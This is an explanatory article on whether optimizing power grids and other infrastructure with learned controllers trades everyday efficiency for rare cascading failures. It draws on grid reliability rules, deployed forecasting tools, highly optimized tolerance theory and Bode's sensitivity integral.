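# Does AI Optimization of Infrastructure Trade Everyday Efficiency for Rare Catastrophic Failure?

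## Learned controllers, spare capacity and cascades

Infrastructure optimization means using calculation to run power grids, water networks and supply chains at the lowest cost their physical limits allow. Engineers have done this with explicit mathematical models for decades. More recently, operators have added machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data or simulated practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. A *learned controller* is software of this kind that chooses control actions, such as how much power a plant should produce or when a pump should start. Learned controllers cut cost and waste, but some of the apparent waste may be spare capacity that keeps one broken part from causing others to fail. If so, making everyday operation cheaper may also lead to rare and very large accidents.

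### Three lines and one fault

Suppose three identical power lines run from a power station to a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW) before it overheats. The city draws 180 MW, so each line carries 60 MW. A tree falls on one line, which trips, meaning that its circuit breaker opens and disconnects it. The other two lines now carry 90 MW each, which is still within their limits, so the city doesn't lose power.

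On another day the city draws 240 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, still well below its limit. The same tree falls, and the two surviving lines must carry 120 MW each. One of them trips, leaving the last line to carry the full 240 MW. It trips too, and the city loses power.

That chain is a *cascade*, in which each failure puts stress on other parts and makes them fail. The *margin* is the spare capacity a system has left before its parts reach the limit at which they fail. It was 40 MW per line on the first day and 20 MW on the second. The damage was not proportional to the lost margin, because one fallen tree causes no outage at any load up to 200 MW but blacks out the whole city at 201 MW.

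Grid operators guard against this with the *N-1 rule*, under which losing any one of a grid's N components must not overload another. For the three lines, the rule caps the load at 200 MW, or two-thirds of their combined capacity. With ten lines the cap would be nine-tenths, so a larger network can meet the rule with a smaller share of its capacity idle.

The rule visibly reduces output, but its benefit is mostly invisible. Suppose a line trips once a year and a blackout lasts five hours. Running at 240 MW instead of 200 delivers an extra 40 MW all year, about 350,000 megawatt-hours, while the yearly blackout loses 1,200. Running at 240 MW therefore delivers far more energy on average, and it remains the better choice unless a lost megawatt-hour does roughly 290 times as much harm as a delivered one does good. Blackouts can do that much harm, since hospitals, pumps and traffic lights stop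 together, but a calculation based only on average output leaves out that harm.

Real grids are in some ways more forgiving than this example, because an overloaded line usually takes minutes to heat and sag, which gives operators time to act. But power does not divide equally among lines, and a fault can push flow onto a weak line far away. Definitions of a cascade also differ. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, defines it as an "uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements" that ends in a widespread interruption, as quoted in *Cascading* (2025), an entry in the online glossary ps-wiki. A working group of the engineers' association IEEE uses a wider definition, quoted in ps-wiki's *Cascading Outage* (2025), which includes chains of dependent outages that stop before any customer loses power. Anyone who counts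 cascades has to choose between these definitions, because only the wider one includes such near misses.

Planners also test for more than single losses. An earlier version of NERC's planning standard, summarized in CAISO's *Contingency Category Comparison*, adds a fault combined with a stuck circuit breaker, two overlapping losses, and the loss of lines that share a tower. (CAISO, the California Independent System Operator, runs most of that state's grid.) If a generator fails and operators have had time to readjust, the next single loss must not force them to cut off customers. But the list is finite. NERC's definition of operating reliability, in ps-wiki's *Operating Reliability* (2025), covers losses from "credible contingencies", and planners set aside no margin for a combination that nobody thought credible. The theory of highly optimized tolerance starts from this lack of margin and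 traces rare large losses to designs tuned against expected hazards.

### How the cheapest schedule uses up margin

Operators choose their schedules with a calculation called *optimal power flow*. Given the demand at each place, the running cost of each generator and the limits of each line, it finds the cheapest generation schedule that balances supply with demand, keeps every line within its limits and holds voltages in bounds. Carpentier first formulated the full version in 1962, according to *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, a series from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets in the US. Operators solve approximate forms of it every year for planning, every day for the next day's market and as often as every five minutes to balance the grid. Fifty years after Carpentier's formulation, there was still no fast and robust method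 for solving the full problem, and FERC estimated that a good one could save tens of billions of dollars a year.

The city in the earlier example, which draws 240 MW, could also buy power from a local plant at $50 per megawatt-hour, compared with $20 from the distant station. If the only condition is that no line exceeds 100 MW, the cheapest schedule is to import all 240 MW, for $4,800 an hour. If the schedule must also meet the N-1 rule, the cheapest option is to import 200 MW and buy 40 MW locally, for $6,000 an hour. The rule therefore adds $1,200 to the cost of every hour to protect against a tree fall that may happen once a year.

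The second schedule uses all 200 MW of line capacity. The calculation doesn't reward a safety margin unless the conditions require one, so the cheapest schedule tends to run right up to some of its limits. Its safety therefore depends on how good those limits are. In one of the FERC studies, researchers added limits on electrical current to small standard test grids, and costs rose by up to 25 percent. The grids were artificial and the limits were chosen to rule out the previous cheapest schedule, but the figure gives an idea of how strong the incentive to loosen a limit can be.

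Conventional optimization has produced large savings without machine learning. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and power market across much of the central United States, used it to decide which plants to run and at what output. The region saved between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010. INFORMS (2011), the professional society for operations research, announced the savings when it gave MISO its annual prize. The figure comes from MISO's own value study and covers the new markets as a whole. Part of the savings came from a reduced need to build new plants and lines. Pressure on spare capacity therefore predates AI, and critics of learned controllers have to show what these controllers add to it.

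A conventional optimizer works from an explicit model of the grid. It solves the problem again each time conditions change, and either its answer meets every written condition or it returns no valid answer. A learned controller does most of its computation beforehand, in training. Engineers fit its parameters to thousands of past cases, or adjust them until its choices score well in a simulator. In use, it turns measurements into an action almost instantly. But a line limit affects its choices only through penalties in the score or patterns in the examples, unless engineers add a *shield*, a fixed check that blocks actions beyond a stated limit. Good scores in training also don't guarantee good performance when the grid meets conditions unlike those in training, a difference known as *distribution shift*. A conventional optimizer has a similar weakness, because an error in its model, such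 as a wrong line rating, can make its answer unsafe.

Many current systems mix the two. FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference* (2026) lists a talk planned for a July 2026 conference on market software, in which researchers from the equipment maker GE Vernova were to present a model trained on thousands of solved scheduling problems. The model predicts which constraints will matter so that the conventional solver can drop the rest, and it cut solving time by up to 87 percent. The solver still picks the schedule. The new risk is that the model wrongly drops a constraint, but checking the finished schedule against the full list would catch the error.

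### What learned systems do in 2026

How much a learned system can affect margin depends on whether it forecasts, advises a person or acts by itself. The best-documented examples on power grids forecast or advise.

Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses Quartz Solar, a learned model that combines satellite images with weather data to forecast solar power up to 36 hours ahead. Control room staff use the forecast when they decide how much generation to hold in reserve, but the model issues no commands itself, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. NESO puts the saving at about £30 million a year and thinks it could reach £150 million by 2035. In *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), the developer, Open Climate Fix, describes the £30 million as an estimate of avoided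 imbalance costs.

NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the average error of national forecasts for up to two hours ahead fell from 650 MW under the operator's 2021 method to 233 MW, a cut of 64 percent. A later model reduced it to about 190 MW. When the project team fed the forecasts into a tool for setting reserves and replayed past conditions, the recommended reserve fell by almost 100 MW. A forecast that doesn't control any equipment can therefore still reduce the reserve margin, because the person reading it may decide to hold less reserve.

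That reduction need not make the grid less safe, because if the errors really are smaller, less reserve gives the same protection. The danger is on the worst days. Open Climate Fix reports that its tool cut the average error by 64 percent but large errors by only half. The two figures may cover different periods, but if they are comparable, an operator who cut reserve in proportion to the average error would have less protection against the large ones.

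MISO's forecasting model shows the opposite pattern. Its engineers built a model that learns when each outside supplier's demand forecast tends to go wrong and weights the suppliers hour by hour. On past data, the model cut the average error by 14 percent and the error at the system's peak hour by more than 40 percent, according to the abstract in FERC's agenda. The test covered a limited period, and MISO was still assessing the model under different kinds of weather. Until now, MISO has adjusted its forecasts for risk, especially in extreme weather, when past data are scarcest.

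The clearest case of a learned system that advises on margin is also British, and concerns reserve, the generation that stands ready to cover forecast errors and plant breakdowns. Under the older method, as NESO describes it, staff used three years of data to set basic levels for a whole season, and those levels varied only with the time and type of day. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023), from NESO's predecessor National Grid ESO, describes a replacement model that estimates the likely range of error from solar, wind, demand and unreliable plants under current conditions, then recommends enough reserve to meet a chosen level of risk. A dashboard shows operators which factors drove each recommendation. The model recommended 380 MW less upward reserve than the existing method, and about the same downward reserve. In July 2023 the operator was preparing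 to run it in shadow mode, in which staff see its recommendations alongside those of the existing method.

An earlier proof of concept aimed for a 1-in-365 risk of reserve falling short. According to NESO's project summary, it had fewer shortfalls than the existing approach at four hours' notice, and its average and largest shortfalls were both smaller. This is evidence against a simple trade of efficiency for safety. A fixed seasonal level holds too much reserve on calm days and too little on difficult ones, and a better rule can reduce both errors. Still, a target of this kind limits how often reserve falls short but not by how much. A replay of past years also cannot include a day worse than any on record. NESO calls the choice of reserve "a balance between risk and cost" in *Regional Reserve (DRS)*, a follow-up project that set out to estimate the need for reserve in each region.

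In California, language models help staff review requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. These reviews affect the grid's margin, because two badly timed outages can leave a region one fault away from overload. CAISO called the work a pilot in its *California ISO 2025 Year in Review*. By 2026 it was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the vendor, OATI. Staff at CAISO's regional coordination center receive more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and the reviews take about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the software analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies, but reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro reports that the software saves time but does not say how many of the 40 hours remain.

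Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that individual utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and poor records hold back wider use. One expert told her that few utilities could trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. Investigators would need those details after a large failure. A New York audit has warned of "growing dependency" on such tools, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

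Other projects are at an earlier stage. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026). NESO's Volta program aims to replace the British dispatch system, which tells plants when to run. Slides published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, describe machine-learned inputs, optimizers that look several steps ahead and decision support for the control room. In that design, the learned models feed a conventional calculation. The US Department of Energy has set a goal of using AI to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

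Software can also free up margin by changing the limits themselves. Utilities traditionally gave each line a fixed rating that assumed hot weather, although lines can carry more in a cold wind. FERC now requires ratings that follow air temperature, and its conference agenda includes the question of how new software helps operators find "latent grid capacity". Suppose that on a cold day each of the three lines can carry 120 MW. An operator using the old rating loads them with 200 MW in total, so if one trips, the other two carry 100 MW each, with 20 MW each to spare. With the true rating, the operator loads them with 240 MW, and a trip leaves no spare capacity. Both operators obey the N-1 rule, but the second carries a fifth more power on the same lines by giving up a margin that the first had without knowing it.

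Water networks and supply chains involve the same choice, but with different kinds of margin. A water utility can use a learned demand forecast to run its pumps when electricity is cheap, and its margin is the water left in its tanks. A retailer can use such a forecast to hold less stock, and its margin is the stock left in the warehouse. Retail software often places routine orders without a person approving each one, so a forecast error can lead directly to a wrong order. Google's data centers also use a learned system that controls cooling by itself.

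### Three claims to test

Asking whether such systems trade everyday efficiency for catastrophe requires a way to describe how often large failures happen. Many quantities, such as people's heights, cluster around an average, and extreme values are vanishingly rare. Other quantities have a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which very large events are far more common than a bell curve or an exponential would allow. The usual model is a power law:

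P(size exceeds x) ∝ x^(−α)

α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means that very large events are more common. At α = 1, doubling the size halves the frequency. If a grid has ten blackouts a year larger than 100 MW, it has five larger than 200 MW and 2.5 larger than 400 MW. It has one larger than 1,600 MW about every 19 months. Under an exponential law with the same frequencies at 100 and 200 MW, a blackout larger than 1,600 MW would happen about once in 3,300 years.

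With a heavy tail, an average taken over a few quiet years can also leave out a large part of the long-run loss. At α = 1, blackouts between 1,600 and 3,200 MW add up to as much lost power over the long run as those between 100 and 200 MW, because they are sixteen times as large but occur one-sixteenth as often.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a new controller halves the number of blackouts above 100 MW, from ten a year to five, but lowers α from 1 to 0.7. Blackouts above any threshold up to about 1,000 MW become rarer. Above higher thresholds they become more common, and those above 10,000 MW go from one a decade to two. A three-year trial of either controller would probably include no blackouts that large, so the new one would look like an improvement. A successful trial therefore cannot rule out the suspected trade of fewer small blackouts for more very large ones.

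The title question contains three claims, which need separate tests:

1. Optimization reduces cost or small failures.
2. Optimization makes large failures more likely or larger.
3. Learned controllers do this more than conventional optimization does.

The first claim is well supported on cost, from MISO's markets to the British solar forecast, although most of the figures come from the operators and vendors who built the systems. Even if it is true, it is little evidence for or against the second. In tests on past data, the British reserve model held less reserve and also fell short less often. Savings become dangerous through *margin erosion*, the gradual loss of a safety gain because operators then run the system closer to its limits. This takes longer to appear than most pilots last, so testing the second claim requires decades of outage records or simulations that cover equally long periods.

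Testing the third claim fairly requires exposing learned controllers and conventional optimizers to the same faults at equal margin or equal cost. If a learned controller runs a grid with less margin and has larger blackouts, the smaller margin may be the cause, and a conventional optimizer with the same margin might do as badly. The British reserve trial does not settle the claim because it compared machine learning with a coarse seasonal rule. A simpler statistical method with daily updates might have captured much of the 380 MW.

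Distribution shift is the main reason to expect learned systems to be worse, but their speed is a serious reason to expect them to be better. A planner with slow software can check only a limited set of faults and weather conditions. Hamann, whose talk appears in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, argues that fast AI models could raise the number of scenarios from thousands to billions and expose weaknesses that planners now miss. Planners who find a dangerous combination can set margin aside for it, but a search that finds none could lead them to load the lines more heavily.

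## Why optimized designs can suffer rare large losses

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why carefully designed systems still suffer occasional enormous failures. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle developed it in the late 1990s. It gives a direct reason to suspect that optimization makes large failures worse. *Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) traces heavy tails to a trade-off among output, the cost of protection and tolerance of risk. A designer with limited protection puts most of it where trouble is common. Rare hazards get little, so the loss is large when one strikes, even if the designer made no mistake.

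### A forest with firebreaks

The standard example is an imaginary forest. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a shorter paper with the same main title, places it on a 32-by-32 grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree it can reach by spreading between neighboring occupied cells, and empty cells stop it. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees after the fire, averaged over all the places the spark might land.

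Suppose a forester plants the trees at random. At low densities the trees stand in small, separate clumps, so a fire burns only one, and planting more trees produces more timber. When trees fill about 59 percent of the cells, the clumps begin to join into one that stretches across the forest. Beyond that point a single spark can burn much of the forest, and planting more trees lowers the yield.

A forester who chooses where to leave gaps can do much better. In the example, sparks fall most often in one corner and become very rare farther away. Carlson and Doyle used a program that plants one tree at a time, always in the cell that raises the expected yield most. This produces a dense forest of compact patches separated by lines of empty cells, with smaller patches where sparks are more common. On average, more than 90 percent of the grid still has trees after the spark.

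Fire sizes in this forest have a power-law tail, even though the spark probabilities fall off like the tail of a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle chose that spark distribution to show that the heavy tail comes from the design, not the hazard. A firebreak takes up cells that could hold trees, and where sparks are rare it would almost never stop a fire, so the best plan leaves a large patch of trees unbroken there.

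At a given density, the designed forest has much smaller fires on average than a random one, so design did not necessarily make the forest more dangerous. Even at the density that suits it best, the random forest has a distribution of fire sizes with a heavier tail than any of the designed forests that Carlson and Doyle compare with it. But the designed forest is much more sensitive to change. A shift in where sparks tend to fall or a single tree in a firebreak can matter a great deal, while in a random forest the location of sparks makes no difference and one extra tree changes almost nothing.

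### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, replace the forest with a simpler model that they can solve exactly. A designer faces several hazards. Hazard i strikes with probability p_i and causes a loss x_i, and the designer can spend a resource r_i to make that loss smaller. Apart from constants that do not affect the division of the resource, the loss is

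x_i = r_i^(−β)

The number β describes how well protection works. At β = 1, doubling the resource halves the loss, and at β = 2 it cuts the loss to a quarter. The designer has a total resource R and wants the lowest average loss:

minimize Σ p_i r_i^(−β), subject to Σ r_i = R

At the best division, moving a little resource from one hazard to another cannot help. The last unit spent must therefore save the same amount everywhere. For hazard i that saving is the rate at which p_i r_i^(−β) falls as r_i grows, so for some number λ that is the same for every hazard,

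β p_i r_i^(−β−1) = λ

Solving for the resource gives

r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

Common hazards get more protection than rare ones, though less than in proportion to their probability. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

x_i ∝ p_i^(−β/(1+β))

and solving for the probability gives

p_i ∝ x_i^(−(1+1/β))

The probability of a hazard therefore falls as a power of the loss it causes. Doyle and Carlson point out that data compression is an exception. The "loss" there is the length of a code word, which falls with the logarithm of the resource, so the best design has no power-law tail. The weight of the tail depends on how quickly extra protection reduces a loss.

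To illustrate the designer's tradeoff, suppose β = 1, R = 1, and three hazards have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The designer divides the resource among them in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, which are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss with an equal split | Resource at the optimum | Loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.703 | 1.42 |
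| Occasional | 0.09 | 3.00 | 0.222 | 4.50 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.074 | 13.49 |
| Average loss | | 3.00 | | 1.82 |

Compared with the equal split, the optimum reduces the average loss by 39 percent. Nine in ten events do less than half as much damage, but the largest loss more than quadruples. This is the suspected trade of everyday efficiency for rare catastrophe, and it results from minimizing the average loss using correct probabilities.

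### Accepted losses and wrong assumptions

The designer knew how likely the rare hazard was and accepted the loss of 13.49, judging that more protection against the hazard would sacrifice too much elsewhere. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that such losses alone make maximizing yield a poor goal, because disastrous fires happen too often even when every firebreak is intact and the sparks fall as expected. Better data would not remove these losses. The designer would need a different goal, such as the risk-averse one that Newman and colleagues propose.

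Wrong assumptions about the hazards add further losses. Suppose the rare hazard becomes more likely and the most common one less likely, but the designer keeps the old division of resources. Each percentage point of probability that shifts to the rare hazard adds 0.12 to the average loss, because a loss of 13.49 replaces one of 1.42. When the rare hazard's probability reaches about 10.8 percent, the average loss is 3.00 and the design is no better than an equal split. A designer who knew the new probabilities could have achieved an average of 2.32, so 0.68 of the increase comes from planning for the old ones. The rest was unavoidable because the hazards got worse.

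The optimized design loses its advantage only if the rare hazard's probability reaches 10.8 percent, almost eleven times the original. If the hazard were five times as common as expected, the optimized design would still average 2.30, well below 3.00. But errors large enough to erase the advantage are easy to make about rare events. A record of 100 events has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of a hazard with a probability of 1 percent. A designer who estimated probabilities directly from such a record would give that hazard no protection, and its loss in the formula would then have no upper limit. In a real system, the loss would be limited by the size of the whole system. Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong probabilities can misdirect protection, "sometimes with disastrous effects", and that the danger is greatest for rare hazards because they already have so little protection.

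The forest is even more sensitive to a change in where sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle report that when sparks fall evenly across a forest designed for a bell curve of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. The big patches of trees were tolerable only because sparks almost never landed in them, and evenly spread sparks land there more often.

A design flaw can do similar damage even if the hazard doesn't change. Suppose one spark in five lands in a patch of 5 trees, and one in a hundred lands in the neighboring patch of 100. The two patches lose an average of 2 trees per spark. If a tree grows in the firebreak between them, they become one patch of 106 trees that burns whenever a spark lands in either part, and the average loss rises to about 22 trees. The frequent small fires now spread into the area that the designer had left unprotected because fires rarely started there.

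Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly deal with such uncertainty by aiming for less than the peak yield. In the forest, this means planting fewer trees than the calculation recommends, and on a grid it means keeping a safety margin. Both reduce output somewhat on ordinary days.

An investigator has to examine the designers' goal and the hazards they knew about to identify accepted losses, and compare the conditions they planned for with those that occurred to identify wrong assumptions. After a single blackout, it may be hard to tell which was responsible. If a rare combination of faults causes a huge outage, planners may have underestimated the probability of that combination, or estimated it correctly and judged protection too expensive.

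### Testing the exponents

Many processes produce power laws, so finding one is weak evidence for highly optimized tolerance (HOT). The tail exponent α is a stricter test, but different versions of the theory predict different values for it.

Newman and colleagues solved the forest model on paper by treating patch size as something that varies smoothly from place to place. Where sparks fall with density p, a patch of area s costs p·s in burned trees. It also needs firebreaks, which take up space in proportion to s^(−1/2), because small patches have more edge for their area. The cheapest compromise is s ∝ p^(−2/3). When the sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that a spark lands somewhere with density below p is itself proportional to p. Therefore

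P(fire larger than s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

The predicted exponent is 3/2, and simulations by Newman and colleagues on a 128 by 128 grid agreed with it. Carlson and Doyle's earlier simulation gave an exponent of about 1, but Newman and colleagues suggest that simulation may have produced too few data points for an accurate estimate. Real forest fires have an exponent of about 1/2, well below both values.

The resource model does better. In a forest with square patches, doubling the density of firebreaks halves the side of each patch and cuts its area to a quarter, so β = 2. If hazards of many sizes fill the range, summing the probabilities p_i ∝ x_i^(−(1+1/β)) gives a tail exponent of 1/β, which is 1/2 for forests. Doyle and Carlson found that this prediction closely matched data on 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995.

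| Estimate | Tail exponent α | How much rarer fires 100 times as large are |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues, derivation and simulation | 3/2 | 1,000 times |
| Carlson and Doyle, simulation | about 1 | about 100 times |
| Doyle and Carlson, resource model | 1/2 | 10 times |
| Real forest fires | about 1/2 | about 10 times |

Versions of HOT with α = 1/2 and α = 3/2 lead to opposite conclusions about how much rare disasters matter. At α = 1/2, fires between 1,000 and 10,000 hectares burn about three times as much land in total as fires between 100 and 1,000 hectares, so the largest fires account for most of the long-run loss. At α = 3/2, they burn only about a third as much, and small fires account for most of the loss.

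In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle offer a way to reconcile the smooth calculation with the resource model. They study a forest that is a single line of trees, divided by a limited number of cuts. Where the cuts are close together, patch size changes almost smoothly and the power-law exponent matches the smooth calculation, which gives 2 in one dimension. Where the cuts are far apart, patch size jumps from one patch to the next and the exponent falls to 1, as in the resource model. Large fires start where cuts are far apart, and people mostly record large fires. This would explain why data sets match the resource model. Manning and colleagues know of no clear data that match the smooth version.

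The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the data and depends on an assumption about how people collect them. The three-hazard example shows why it needs that assumption. Losses of at least 4.50 happen in 10 percent of events, and losses of at least 13.49 in 1 percent. A threefold increase in size therefore makes losses ten times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2, not the 1/β = 1 that the resource model seems to imply. The exponent equals 1/β only when the sizes are close enough together. Manning and colleagues suggest that this happens when a data set combines many separately optimized systems, or covers one system over a long time, but they leave a full analysis of such mixtures to later work.

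Unmanaged forests weaken the exponent as evidence of optimization. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody designed the forests in their data by optimizing them as a whole. They also report that recent fires have much the same exponent as historical fires in which people did not intervene. They explain that a fire spreads as a front until a barrier stops it, and that a river or ridge works as well as a firebreak. A later paper, *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, describes another explanation, in which ecological adaptation does the optimizing. Either explanation may be right, but if managed and unmanaged forests have the same tail, the tail cannot show whether anyone optimized the forest.

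The same caution applies to power grids. Manning and colleagues list power outages among the data that the resource model fits, but this fit would not show that optimization caused the large outages, because a rival theory also predicts power laws. That theory, self-organized criticality, holds that a system's own slow dynamics lead to failures of all sizes. Its standard forest model gives an exponent of about 0.15, which fits forest fires badly, but the poor fit is stronger evidence against that model than for deliberate design.

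### The Bode sensitivity integral

HOT describes how a designer divides protection among hazards. An older result, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, describes a similar limit for feedback controllers. These controllers measure what a system is doing and correct it, as when a power plant produces more whenever the grid's frequency drops.

Feedback corrections take time. If demand drifts upward over several minutes, the controller can easily keep up. If demand swings up and down about as fast as the controller can respond, a correction for the upswing may arrive during the downswing and make it worse. The sensitivity S(ω) measures this effect for disturbances that oscillate at the rate ω. It is the size of the disturbance's effect with the controller divided by its size without. At |S| = 0.5 the controller halves the disturbance, and at |S| = 2 it doubles it. In a linear system, where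 doubling the input doubles the output, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of the controller and the equipment around the feedback loop. Bode's integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

A halving and a doubling have logarithms of equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel when they cover frequency ranges of equal width. Suppose a controller halves every disturbance slower than one radian per second. If the unavoidable amplification is spread evenly over a range of the same width, the controller doubles the disturbances there. If the range is a quarter as wide, the controller multiplies them by 16. If it is ten times as wide, the controller increases them by only 7 percent.

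Designers can rarely spread the amplification so thinly that nobody notices, although that last figure suggests they could. The control engineer Gunter Stein explained why in a 1989 lecture, later published as Stein (2003). Above a certain speed, real equipment no longer responds predictably, so the designer has to fit nearly all the improvement and all the amplification below that speed. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but cannot get rid of it.

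For a system that runs away when nobody controls it, the integral is positive, so there must be more amplification than damping. Stein's example is a stick balanced upright on a hand. A person can make useful corrections up to about twice a second. If all the stick's mass is at the top, the integral gives a lowest possible average sensitivity over that range of about 2.2 for a one-meter stick and about 4.8 for a 25-centimeter stick. The shorter stick falls faster, and small errors of the hand have larger effects.

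For the integral in Bode's formula to be zero, the system must be stable without the controller, and the response around the loop must fade at least as fast as 1/ω² for fast disturbances. (In technical terms, the loop needs at least two more poles than zeros.) Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, work through a loop that fades more slowly. Its integral is −π/2, so the damping outweighs the amplification. Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, notes that the response of practical mechanical systems usually fades at least as fast as 1/ω, which is enough for the strict balance in some systems but not in others.

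Bode's original result does not cover neural networks because they are generally not linear. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) makes this point about learning-based control and describes related limits derived from information theory. These limits apply to any causal controller, meaning one whose actions depend only on present and past measurements. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (2019) adds that they hold regardless of which algorithm an engineer uses or how its parameters are tuned. They therefore apply to neural networks, even though a neural network can approximate almost any function.

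In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) find a similar trade-off in large networks with linear dynamics. No design maximizes both a network's tolerance of changes in the strength of its connections and how efficiently it responds to outside signals.

In Bode's integral, ω measures how fast a disturbance oscillates, not how rare it is, so the integral does not predict how often large failures happen. Its connection with rare failures is indirect. A good designer puts the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur, much as the forester leaves large patches where few sparks land. If new equipment later produces oscillations at those frequencies, the controller will amplify them, so distribution shift can make a sensible design dangerous here too.

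### From the models to a real grid

Neither result proves that a particular grid becomes more fragile when its operator adds a learned controller. Carlson and Doyle write that their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and such models differ from a grid in several important ways.

The effect of optimization depends on the starting point. In the three-hazard example, the equal split happened to give the rare hazard plenty of protection. Suppose instead that an operator, through habit or old data, had divided the resource into 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The losses would be 2.00, 2.22 and 20.00, with an average of 2.20. Moving to the optimum would lower the average to 1.82 and the largest loss to 13.49. A grid with badly placed reserves could likewise become both cheaper to run and safer. The British reserve model may be an example.

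The models also hold the total amount of protection fixed, but a real operator can reduce it. Suppose the operator moves from the equal split to the optimum, which lowers the average loss from 3.00 to 1.82, and then saves money by cutting the total resource by 39 percent, which brings the average back to 3.00. By the usual measure, average loss, the system is no worse than it was at the start, but the rare hazard now causes a loss of 22.2, compared with 3.00 under the equal split and 13.49 before the cut. In this example, the margin erosion raises the largest loss almost as much as the optimization itself does. A study that compares two controllers at equal margin would miss this effect.

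HOT's resource model also simplifies protection by assuming that each hazard has its own resource and strikes independently of the others. On a grid, spare capacity on one line can help after many different faults, so margin added for a common fault may also protect against a rare one. But a storm can cause several faults at once and use up that shared margin. HOT also assumes a single engineer, but no one designer controls a whole grid. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the engineer with many players who each optimize for themselves, which is closer to a power market with many owners.

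The arguments so far apply to both learned and conventional controllers. If both find the optimum for the same average loss, they leave the system exposed to the same rare disasters. The limits on feedback also apply to both. A grid's existing controllers amplify some disturbances, and a learned replacement could have a higher or lower peak amplification. Engineers would have to measure both to find out.

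Wrong assumptions about faults may be harder to spot in a learned controller than in a conventional plan. A conventional planner writes down a list of faults, which colleagues can check. A learned controller's fault probabilities are implicit in its training cases, so a fault that never occurs there has, in effect, a probability of zero, although engineers can deliberately add rare faults to a simulator. The software can also introduce new kinds of failure. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that most complexity in advanced systems exists to make them robust, but that this added complexity can itself become a source of fragility.

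The danger from HOT would be most direct where an optimizer does not have to obey the N-1 rule, which requires the same protection for a component that fails every month as for one that fails once in fifty years. A designer who minimized average loss would consider much of that protection wasted and move it from the reliable components to the unreliable ones. The rule prevents this for any optimizer that must obey it, whether learned or conventional. A controller trained only to achieve a good average score can still shift protection this way, and if its training cases are accurate, doing so will improve its score.

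## Optimizing against large losses as well as average cost

Newman and colleagues changed the designer's goal to avoid the large losses that come with minimizing average cost. Their method, "constrained optimization with limited deviations", uses a *risk-averse objective*, which counts large losses more than in proportion to their size. The resulting design performs somewhat worse on average but makes disasters much rarer. The loss in average performance was small in their model forest but can be larger in other systems, and the method works only for disasters that the designer has thought to include.

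### A risk-averse forester

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which says how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding. Newman and colleagues use

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns. This α measures risk aversion and is not the tail exponent, although both have the same letter. At α = 1, every lost tree counts equally, so the forester simply maximizes yield. Below 1, trees count for more as fewer remain. At α = −3, losing one more tree matters 16 times as much when half the forest has burned as when none has. For any negative α, losing the whole forest has a utility of minus infinity, so the forester avoids it at any price.

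The forester has a fixed amount of firebreak and chooses patch sizes that maximize average utility. In two dimensions, the best plan satisfies

p · s^(3/2) · (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

where p is the density of sparks at a given place, s is the size of the patch there, and λ is the same everywhere. With the same bell curve of sparks as before, this gives

P(fire larger than s) ∝ s^(−3/2) · (1 − s)^(1−α)

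The first factor is the power law that results from maximizing yield, and the second cuts off the power law's tail. At α = −3, the second factor equals (1 − s)^4, which hardly affects fires that burn 1 percent of the forest. But it makes fires larger than half the forest 16 times rarer than extrapolating the power law from small fires would give, and it rules out a fire that burns the whole forest.

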